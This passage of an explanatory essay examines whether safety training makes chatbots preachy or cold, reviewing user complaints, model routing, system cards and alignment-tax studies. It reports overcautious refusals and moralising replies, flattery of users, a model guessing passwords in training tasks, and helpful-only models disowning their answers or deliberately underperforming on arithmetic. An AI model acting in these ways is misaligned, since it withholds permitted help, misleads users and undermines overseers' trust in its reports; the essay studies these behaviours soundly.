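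His explanation may have failed because people who want harmful material also say that it's for a story. Anthropic's reviewers listed Opus 5's tendency to accept fictional framings too easily as a weakness, and noted a similar problem with Mythos 5.1 when users said a request was academic. A model trained to resist these excuses will sometimes reject a real novelist's explanation.

Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its guardrails to reassure the government, which had accused Fable 5 of being a security risk. His own experience doesn't fit that explanation well. He had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but a new filter for all models should have affected all five. His ranking doesn't show training getting steadily stricter either, because Sonnet 4.6 is older than Opus 4.7. In a poll beside the article, 36% of 168 voters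 called Claude too preachy and 39% reported no problems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, published eleven days before the article, reports that the model gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies than Sonnet 4.6. These are replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. The card does not identify the cause of the increase.

### Moving emotional conversations to another model

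In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan it. A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. The announcement doesn't mention the lawsuit. OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

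By the end of September, the router's scope seemed wider. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the router decides separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced the statement.

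Someone grieving for a parent might therefore get one reply from GPT-4o, the next from a more careful model, and the third from GPT-4o again. Even if each reply were good by itself, the conversation could feel wrong because the voice keeps changing when the user cares about it. In this case users were right about the cause, as OpenAI confirmed.

Neither announcement reports how often the router switches models, but such a router will tend to produce many false alarms because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly 96% of its alarms would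 be false. OpenAI does say that its own system for finding unsafe conversations has to tolerate some false positives.

In Anthropic's tests, several scores for good conduct fell slightly when Fable 5.1's filters switched conversations to older Claude models, because the older models were less well aligned. Those filters cover cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so the result isn't direct evidence about emotional conversations.

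On 3 October 2025 OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped over several months by writing ideal replies, rating different models' replies and giving advice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on conversations chosen for their difficulty. The share of replies that broke no policy rose from 27% to 93% where users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% where they showed unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. In separate comparisons with GPT-4o, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version.

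The gains came with a deliberate change in how ChatGPT talks to people who are fond of it. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and tells them they deserve connection with others too. This may be good advice for someone who is withdrawing from friends, but it is a small lecture to someone who meant the remark as a compliment.

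Users who missed GPT-4o as a companion have good evidence for part of their complaint, because OpenAI trained a later model to discourage exclusive attachment and published an example of the result. The right reply is not obvious even to experts, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Calming people who are already calm

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, over suicides and delusions, followed in November 2025. GPT-5.2 came out in December, and many users soon felt it was treating them like patients. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that people who only wanted information felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT told them to take a breath or stop spiralling. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

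In a typical case published by OpenAI, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not suggested that they felt broken. OpenAI conceded that the model could sound overbearing and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In March 2026 it released GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to correct this.

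OpenAI confirms the fault but does not say what caused it. The October update is a plausible source. In another of the update's sample exchanges, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT suggests slow breathing, says the experience doesn't mean they are "crazy", and assures them that nobody is judging them. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about dating sounds like a milder version of this. The resemblance suggests a link, but ordinary raters may also have scored reassurance highly without any safety purpose in mind.

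A finding about Mythos 5.1 may help explain why careful replies can sound rehearsed. In one simulated test, a user grew heavily dependent on the model over many months, and the model kept pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. At some points the translation described the exchange as a "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The activity came from an early version of the model, and such translations can be wrong. If this one is right, safety training had taught the model to treat comforting someone as a graded exercise, roughly as the reward explanation would predict.

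The change of tone in GPT-5.3 Instant was also narrower than OpenAI's description suggests. The new reply about San Francisco opens by saying that the trouble usually isn't that there is "something wrong" with people and ends by assuring the user that this is "not a personal failure", although OpenAI says it goes straight to the answer. In these examples, at least, toning down the caution also left the memo format in place. The San Francisco reply has nine numbered headings, up from six, and the archery answer lost its long refusal but is still full of bullet points.

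If the calming language had protected people, removing it should have made the model less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that broke no safety policy, again on deliberately difficult conversations:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
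| Mental health, long simulated conversations | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance, long simulated conversations | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Non-violent crime | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |

Some scores improved and others got worse. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm and sexual content, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model on live traffic. In long simulated conversations about self-harm and mental health, the model kept most of its predecessor's improvement over GPT-5.1 Instant, which suggests that much of the safety measured in them did not depend on the tone that users hated. In the other self-harm test, it kept less than half of the improvement.

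The change may also have made the model worse at medical conversations. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, compared with 55.4% for its predecessor. Its largest loss, about ten points, was in handling possible emergencies, particularly in deciding when to ask for more information before sending someone for care. But it got better at expressing uncertainty when the answer was uncertain. OpenAI changed the whole model, not just its tone, so none of these differences can be attributed to the missing reassurance.

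### When training against flattery goes too far

Companies also train their models not to flatter people. OpenAI had reason to do so after an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o far too agreeable. In a study of 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, Anthropic described the ideal adviser as a "brilliant friend" who speaks frankly. A chatbot that agrees with everything can do real harm to someone deciding whether to leave a job or a marriage.

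Vibesbench argues that this training can go too far. A model trained to resist flattery and false premises may correct users unnecessarily. It may respond with a list of qualifications when a user calls a film the director's best, or with disbelief when a user mentions last week's news.

Training a model to resist false premises could plausibly make it too quick to disagree. The training requires conversations in which the user is wrong, and if users are wrong in most of them, disagreement usually earns the reward. Soubki and colleagues showed the opposite habit forming in their small model, which learned to copy hints because the hints were often right. Hints that were usually wrong should teach distrust by the same process. But a remark about a film is very different from a hint in an arithmetic test, and a well-designed training set would include many users who are right.

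The system cards offer some indirect support. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor and slightly more of a wet blanket. Anthropic later reported an audit of Mythos 5.1 in which other Claude models held about 4,100 test sessions with it and scored the results. It was also less sycophantic than earlier models, but it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth, on being fun or funny, and on the wet-blanket measure. Mythos 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when tested without a system prompt, so a model can become less pleasant to talk to even if it stops refusing such requests.

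Two releases are a small sample, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the loss of warmth to its work on sycophancy. The warmth and sycophancy scores may also be linked by definition, since Anthropic counts excessive praise as sycophancy and a judge may well find a reply with less praise colder. The claim that anti-sycophancy training backfires therefore remains an inference by critics, although it is consistent with Anthropic's measurements.

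Disbelief about the news often has a simpler cause, which is outdated information. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Instant about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season, the model named one from the year before. The question contained no false premise to resist. With the same outdated information and a little more confidence, the model would correct a user who was right.

### Does the caution reach harmless subjects?

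Refusals are mostly about sensitive subjects, as the popular explanation predicts. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, that model refused 0.23% of harmless requests, and those it refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. But Anthropic tests for over-refusal only with requests on sensitive subjects, so its tests would miss a model that had become guarded about everyday subjects such as football.

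Many complaints concern subjects that no safety rule covers, such as the café and the novel in Vibesbench's examples. In its comparison of the two Instant models, OpenAI includes a poem about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work, a subject that also calls for no caution. It criticises GPT-5.2 Instant's version for relying on sentiment and abstraction, and prefers the newer model's version for its observed detail, such as a stoop with a chipped blue rail.

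The #keep4o posts that Lai studied ended on 14 August 2025, weeks before OpenAI began routing emotional messages and retrained its default model. These measures can't have caused the first wave of protest, though they may have added to the second in early 2026. Safety training in the original GPT-5 could have contributed to the first wave.

Defenders of the popular explanation can reply that caution learned in one area spreads to others. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's models, Zvi writes, "All knobs that you turn generalize." He thinks adding a new limitation to a model tends to create new problems elsewhere. Marks and colleagues' account of training as the selection of a character suggests the same.

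There is some evidence that trained habits spread, though little of it concerns caution. One example involves guessing passwords, which is close to the opposite of caution. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic discovered that some computer tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords, because they showed it a login screen without giving it a password. Testers then built new tasks in their training environments without that flaw, and the model tried to guess credentials in every one. All the other Claude models they tested did the same, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the habit came from this training run.

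GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about dating is more relevant because it used language suited to a crisis to answer an everyday question. But loneliness is still an emotional subject, and caution about distress could more plausibly spread to it than to baseball or prose. Grush's trouble with financial planning and brainstorming would be better evidence that caution spreads, but he gives no transcript of those conversations and no comparison with an older model.

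In one test by OpenAI, a safety measure did not seem to make everyday chats worse. The company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe replies 39% more often in difficult tests about suicide and self-harm, and 52% more often in tests about harming others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

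A safety measure can therefore help in an emergency without detectable harm to ordinary conversation. Harm was easy to avoid here, because ChatGPT uses the notes only when it detects a serious risk, and most everyday chats contain none. Safety training, however, changes the model that writes every reply, so a fair test of the popular explanation has to compare models with and without that training.

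## What happens when safety training is added or left out?

Companies rarely release two copies of a chatbot that differ only in safety training, so researchers make their own versions to compare. Some add safety training to a finished model and measure which abilities it loses. Others remove safety training from a model that has it and see which abilities return. Most of these experiments use benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems, and few look at how the models talk to people.

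### Early tests of RLHF

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 assistant, did worse than GPT-3 on four public tests after RLHF. SQuAD and DROP test answering questions about a passage of text, HellaSwag tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and the fourth test is French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing the usual updates towards high-reward replies with updates that made ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data more probable. The added updates helped the model retain what it had learned before. Contractors liked the model trained with these added updates as much as the one trained without them.

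Despite InstructGPT's lower test scores, they also preferred its replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. InstructGPT beat a baseline trained only by imitation in 73% of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models beat that baseline in only 30% and 27%. Training on academic tasks had produced worse assistants, so a lower score on such tasks is weak evidence that a model has become worse to talk to.

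InstructGPT could "give long hedging answers to simple questions", a fault users still complain about. Its contractors had put helpfulness first, so the hedging probably didn't come mainly from safety training.

Lin and colleagues later ran what Wang and colleagues call the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which averages the numbers inside the network from before and after RLHF, but a small loss remained.

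Model size also seems to matter. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters showed an alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes their explanation that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". On this view, a large network has room to learn a new skill without forgetting old ones. Many of the later experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they may overstate the tax on much larger commercial models.

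All three studies measured RLHF as a whole, so none can show how much of a loss came from training the model to avoid harm, or how much of a gain came from training it to be useful.

### Safety training and reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested safety training separately. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful questions, making five passes through the set. In one version, DirectRefusal, the same short thought came before every refusal. The other version used examples from the SafeChain dataset, in which the model reasons at length before it responds.

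The researchers measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. They also asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
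| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning trade off against each other when a developer trains them one after the other.

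The loss under DirectRefusal may be steep because a model trained on the same brief thought 5,000 times learns to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Training another copy of the model on harmless questions with equally brief thoughts would show how much of the loss came from brevity and how much from refusal.

Results from two other models also suggest that the loss of accuracy is not simply a result of making a model safer. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on text similar to a model's own does less damage. The same training lowered the GPQA score of the other model, LIMO-32B, by eight points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

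Researchers disagree about how long the safety reasoning should be. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, the opposite of what the table suggests. It also describes a method that freezes the parts of the network most important for reasoning and trains the rest for safety.

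*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes teaching safety with verifiable rewards, the method companies use to train models on mathematics and code. The model first learns to reason about safety by imitation. The developers then pick training examples of moderate difficulty and use reinforcement learning to reward the model on several checkable measures. The paper defines the safety tax as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training. This definition also counts damage that further training on any subject might have done.

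### How much of the loss is avoidable?

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that learning to be safe can overwrite a model's other skills, much as learning a new task can make a network forget an old one. To test this, they changed how two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned safety while keeping the safety examples the same.

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a slight change to each part of the network would affect the error on the training examples. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient *g* for safety and others for general abilities, using about 200 examples each of helpfulness and truthfulness. They then remove from *g* every part that points along the general-ability gradients:

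$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the general-ability gradients. Suppose a network had only two adjustable numbers, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and helpfulness depended only on the first number. The method would discard the 3 and use (0, 4). The model would still become safer, and to a first approximation its helpfulness would stay the same. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the method recomputes the general-ability directions every few steps.

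Sun and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The table compares safety training with and without projection. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and StrongREJECT tests whether it resists harmful requests.

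| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

Projection recovered 97% of the instruction-following ability Qwen had lost and 60% of what Llama had lost, and both models kept most of their new resistance to harmful requests. But Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell further with projection (from 73.5 to 70.6) than with ordinary safety training (to 72.1).

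Older remedies reduced safety more. Mixing 10,000 general examples into Qwen's training, a method similar to the one used to repair InstructGPT, raised its IFEval score only to 56.9 and cut its StrongREJECT score to 73.2. Merging the old and new networks had a similar effect on safety but recovered more of the lost ability.

Qwen therefore got worse at following instructions mostly because of how the training changed the network. The same safety examples could produce a safe model without most of that decline, which weakens the claim that a safer model must be less capable. A company that trains its models less carefully could still cause the same decline. Neither IFEval nor StrongREJECT measures whether a reply is pleasant to read.

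### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared whole replies, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use. They tested four open models, each against a copy that other developers had altered to rarely refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which reply in each pair was more helpful, then judged again with the order reversed.

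Yoon and colleagues call the altered copy's win rate the "safety cost." It would be 50% if safety training made no difference, so only a rate above 50% means that the safety-trained model was less helpful overall.

| Model | Altered copy's win rate in English | Average in five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% |
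| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57.4% | 47.1% |

In English, the safety-trained version won easily for two models, tied for one and lost for one. Yoon and colleagues emphasise the gap between languages, which is large for Qwen2.5 and Gemma. But the safety-trained versions of both models also won more often than they lost in the other languages.

Some of the original models' advantage may come from damage to the altered copies. On general tests in ten languages, the altered copies of Gemma and Qwen3 each scored about four points lower than the originals, while those of Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than one point. A low win rate for the altered Gemma could therefore result from this loss of ability, so it is weak evidence for the benefits of safety training.

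To avoid this problem, Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from the same 60,000 instructions in several languages. One then got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The model without safety examples won 57.9% of the English comparisons, which suggests that the safety examples made answers to borderline questions modestly worse.

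In four other languages, the model without safety training won only 41.6% of comparisons, so the safety-trained model was usually better. Yoon and colleagues attribute the low figure to safety training having little effect outside English. That would explain a result near 50%, but not one well below it. The extra examples also differed in language and in who wrote them, which might have improved the safety-trained model's replies for reasons unrelated to safety.

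Refusals explain only part of these results. On the hardest questions, Gemma refused 22 of 100 in English and 53 of 100 in Vietnamese, while its altered copy refused none. On the other two sets of questions, the difference in refusals was much smaller than the difference in preferences. When both versions had answered, another model gave reasons for each preference, most often practical detail and breadth of coverage, followed by accuracy and clear structure. Tone was an available reason but not among the leading ones.

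Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training makes answers less informative even when the model doesn't refuse. But the judge's reasons cover every preference, including the many cases where the safety-trained reply won, so they are better evidence of what the judge valued than of what safety training removed. A judge looking for useful information would also tend to overlook coldness.

The effect seems to be concentrated near sensitive subjects. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary requests, the gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. The popular explanation predicts this result if caution stays limited to sensitive subjects. The result also weakens the case for blaming safety training for a dull poem or a stiff wedding toast. However, the comparison only measures differences between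 languages, so it would miss a loss that was equally large in all of them.

### Does refusal erase what a model knows?

The word "lobotomised" suggests that safety training destroys something. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues looked for evidence that a model still has the relevant knowledge when it refuses to answer. They gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million responses from people who live there. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people.

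A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, even when it is about to refuse. At that point, Zahraei and colleagues read the probabilities of the permitted survey answers and calculated the average answer they implied. They scored it by its distance from the real survey average:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, an implied answer of 2.5 would score 0.9 if the survey average were 2.2. On the sensitive questions, the answers hidden behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, and the answers that models gave openly scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that had alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", because the model seems to have formed an answer that refusal then blocks. When they switched off refusal inside a model, it gave the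 blocked answer.

They also followed one model, OLMo-32B, through three stages of training: imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then to 36%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed almost the same, so the model refused more often without any measurable loss of knowledge.

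The difference between hidden and open answers is small, and the two groups contain different questions. Relabeling the answer options could also change the result for a single question, so Zahraei and colleagues rely only on averages. When they expanded the sensitive group to 222 questions, the hidden answers were no longer more accurate on average. There is better evidence that models can retain knowledge they refuse to share than that their hidden answers are generally more accurate.

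If warmth works like this knowledge, safety training might hide a livelier manner that a prompt could bring back. But choosing a survey answer is much simpler than joking or following a change of subject, and nobody in this experiment had a conversation with the models.

### Rewarding good conduct

Not all safety training teaches refusal. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach a model fifteen desirable traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in twelve fields, such as law and medicine. Each conversation posed a difficult case where a blanket refusal would have been a poor reply. They compared this model with one given the same amount of training on the usual data.

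The new model was at least as good on every ability tested. Its GPQA score rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and its score on a set of realistic programming tasks rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. It also did better on competition mathematics and on following instructions, but those differences could easily be due to chance. It improved on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and health advice, and got significantly worse on three.

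The reward seems to have caused the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

In conversation, the new model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the other model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the training can make a model "somewhat more conservative even in ordinary user-facing settings". On their tests of unhealthy emotional reliance, refusals rose by 33 percentage points.

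Two of their sample exchanges show how this can feel to a user. In one, someone whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite answer rather than a list of possibilities. The comparison model says it is hay fever, while the new model says hay fever is most likely but adds that it can't diagnose anyone for certain online. In the other, a person who is about to stop taking a sedative while home alone says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calming films. The comparison model lists films, while the new model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the person to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, then suggests films.

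The caveat in the first reply adds little, but the warning in the second could save a life. Tests of science and programming can't detect either change, so a model can become more tiresome to talk to without scoring any lower on them.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a clearer trade-off. He trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as changing a patient's dose of medicine. A safe model would check the medical record before acting. Across all the training combinations, models that scored higher on safety generally scored lower on helpfulness, and the scores fell close to a single line (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once only moved a model to another point on that line.

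Better behaviour was possible, since some training examples scored well on both safety and helpfulness, often by looking up information and then offering the user clear options. Plaut's models did not learn to do this consistently. He also found that safety training was hard to undo, since 84% of the safety gain remained after another round of training for helpfulness alone.

These results may be compatible with OpenAI's, because Plaut used smaller models and trained them by DPO on a fixed set of examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much more capable model. Together, the results suggest that the size of the tax depends heavily on the model and the training method, and that a developer can't assume it will be zero.

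### Taking safety training away

If safety training suppresses a chatbot's warmth, a version without that training should be warmer. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Sosis, Roger and Khursheed, 2026) offers the most direct evidence. The authors worked in MATS, a research training programme, and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They examined five existing helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with every request and use mainly for testing dangerous abilities.

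| Helpful-only model | Some of the faults found |
|---|---|
| Jinx-32B, made from Qwen3-32B | Often gave dangerous advice; disowned its harmful answers when questioned; agreed with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 version | Sometimes wished for fewer restrictions; agreed with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 version | Still refused many harmful requests; disowned its harmful answers when questioned |
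| Claude Opus 4.5 version | Still refused some harmful requests; agreed with delusions |
| Altered Qwen3.5-35B | Showed some misconduct on unrelated questions; agreed with delusions |

Several of the models lacked a consistent character. Jinx and the Sonnet 4.5 version answered harmful requests and then, if the user asked about it, called their own answers inappropriate. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. They behaved more like an assistant with a broken refusal mechanism than one with different values.

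In the test closest to the complaints about cold chatbots, a user described a painful event, such as a breakup or a death, and then asked about something unrelated. The ordinary safety-trained models almost always both expressed sympathy and answered the question. Many of the helpful-only models often answered without mentioning the event. A system prompt calling for empathy and compassion restored some of the sympathy.

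Sosis and colleagues also made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, and many of the same faults appeared. To check whether any further training would have this effect, they trained other copies on the same amount of harmless material. Those copies still refused most harmful requests and showed no severe misconduct, so the misconduct came from what the models learned rather than from further training itself.

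They then tried to repair the faults with character training. They wrote a "constitution" describing a coherent helpful-only assistant and trained the models on conversations about it. A fuller version also used invented documents based on the constitution. After this training, the models misbehaved less and rarely disowned their answers. They also followed a system prompt that told them to refuse harmful requests, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers about China.

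The models still tended to flatter users and agree with delusions, although the training was partly meant to prevent this. When a document in the test suggested that a good score would interfere with their goals, models trained with the invented documents more often did badly on arithmetic on purpose. Even after the fullest character training, the Haiku version remained cold, answering users' questions without acknowledging their distress unless the system prompt asked for compassion.

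### Why might warmth fall?

The loss of sympathy counts against the simplest form of the popular explanation, in which warmth is already there and safety training suppresses it. In these models, removing the restraint made the replies colder. Safety training may have helped to teach sympathy, since developers who train a model to notice users in distress are also likely to reward it for responding kindly.

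The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because developers made most of these models by changing ones that had already been safety-trained. Yoon and colleagues decided against using helpful-only models as a baseline for similar reasons. They note that companies keep such models private and usually build them for testing, with no guarantee that all safety training is gone.

Undoing safety training involves new training, which can itself change how a model behaves. Sosis and colleagues' basic recipe combined answers to harmful requests with mathematics problems, and neither is likely to contain much sympathy for a bereaved user. The models could therefore have become colder because of the new training, not the loss of safety training. The copies trained on harmless material don't settle this, because their results concern refusals and misconduct rather than warmth.

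Unprompted sympathy is also an imperfect measure of good conversation. Someone who mentions a breakup and asks for a train time may welcome a kind word, or may just want the train time. Users of GPT-5.2 Instant complained about reassurance they had not asked for, but a model that left it out would have done worse on this test. The test doesn't cover humour, variety or the ability to keep a conversation going, which many users say they miss.

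The flattery fits the reward explanation better, because most of these models still flattered users after they had largely stopped refusing requests. But training them to comply may itself have made them more agreeable. Sosis and colleagues suggest that a model that learns never to refuse a request may also learn never to question what a user says, however absurd.

Leaving safety training out from the start would avoid some of these problems, but the model might still be cautious. Sosis and colleagues trained several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some often refused harmful requests, although nothing in those transcripts had taught them to refuse.

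## How does a reward become a habit of speech?

Most of the helpful-only models still flattered users, so some of a chatbot's manner probably comes from parts of its training other than safety. The Price equation describes how a trait changes in a single step of reinforcement learning. Another formula describes the end result of training, and it explains how a preference too slight to notice can produce a phrase that stands out to users.

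### From a slight preference to a tic

RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model writes reply *y*, π(*y*) the new probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. The derivation of the best solution in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes only a few lines. At that solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so this quantity must be the same for every reply:

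$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right)$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered results that already existed in physics and control theory.

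Suppose the starting model writes "here's the kicker" in 2% of its replies, and replies with the phrase earn 0.5 more reward than replies without it. If β is 0.25, the formula multiplies the weight of replies with the phrase by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises it from 2 to 14.8. The weight of the other replies stays at 98, so the phrase now appears in 14.8/112.8 of replies, or about 13%. If the difference in reward were 1, the factor would be *e*⁴, or about 54.6, and the phrase would appear in about 53% of replies.

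An advantage of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale means that raters would pick the reply with the phrase 62% of the time if the two replies were otherwise equally good. The next table shows how the share depends on this advantage and on β.

| Reward advantage | How often raters prefer the phrase | Final share, β = 0.5 | Final share, β = 0.25 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
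| 0.5 | 62% | 5.3% | 13% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | 13% | 53% | 99.8% |

Raters who preferred the phrase 62% of the time might not know they liked it. The reward model that learns from their choices scores each reply separately, so the phrase raises the score every time, however common it has become. Someone who reads 20 replies a day would see the phrase about once every two or three days if it appeared in 2% of replies, and two or three times a day if it appeared in 13%.

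Commonly used settings can be far more extreme than those in the table. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the example of two equally likely replies whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, the better-scoring reply ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that without the penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the top-scoring reply, or splits it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward measured people's preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

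The effect also compounds. If a company trains its next model from this one with the same reward, the phrase starts at 13% instead of 2%. Another round with an advantage of 0.5 and β at 0.25 raises it to 53%, and a third to 89%.

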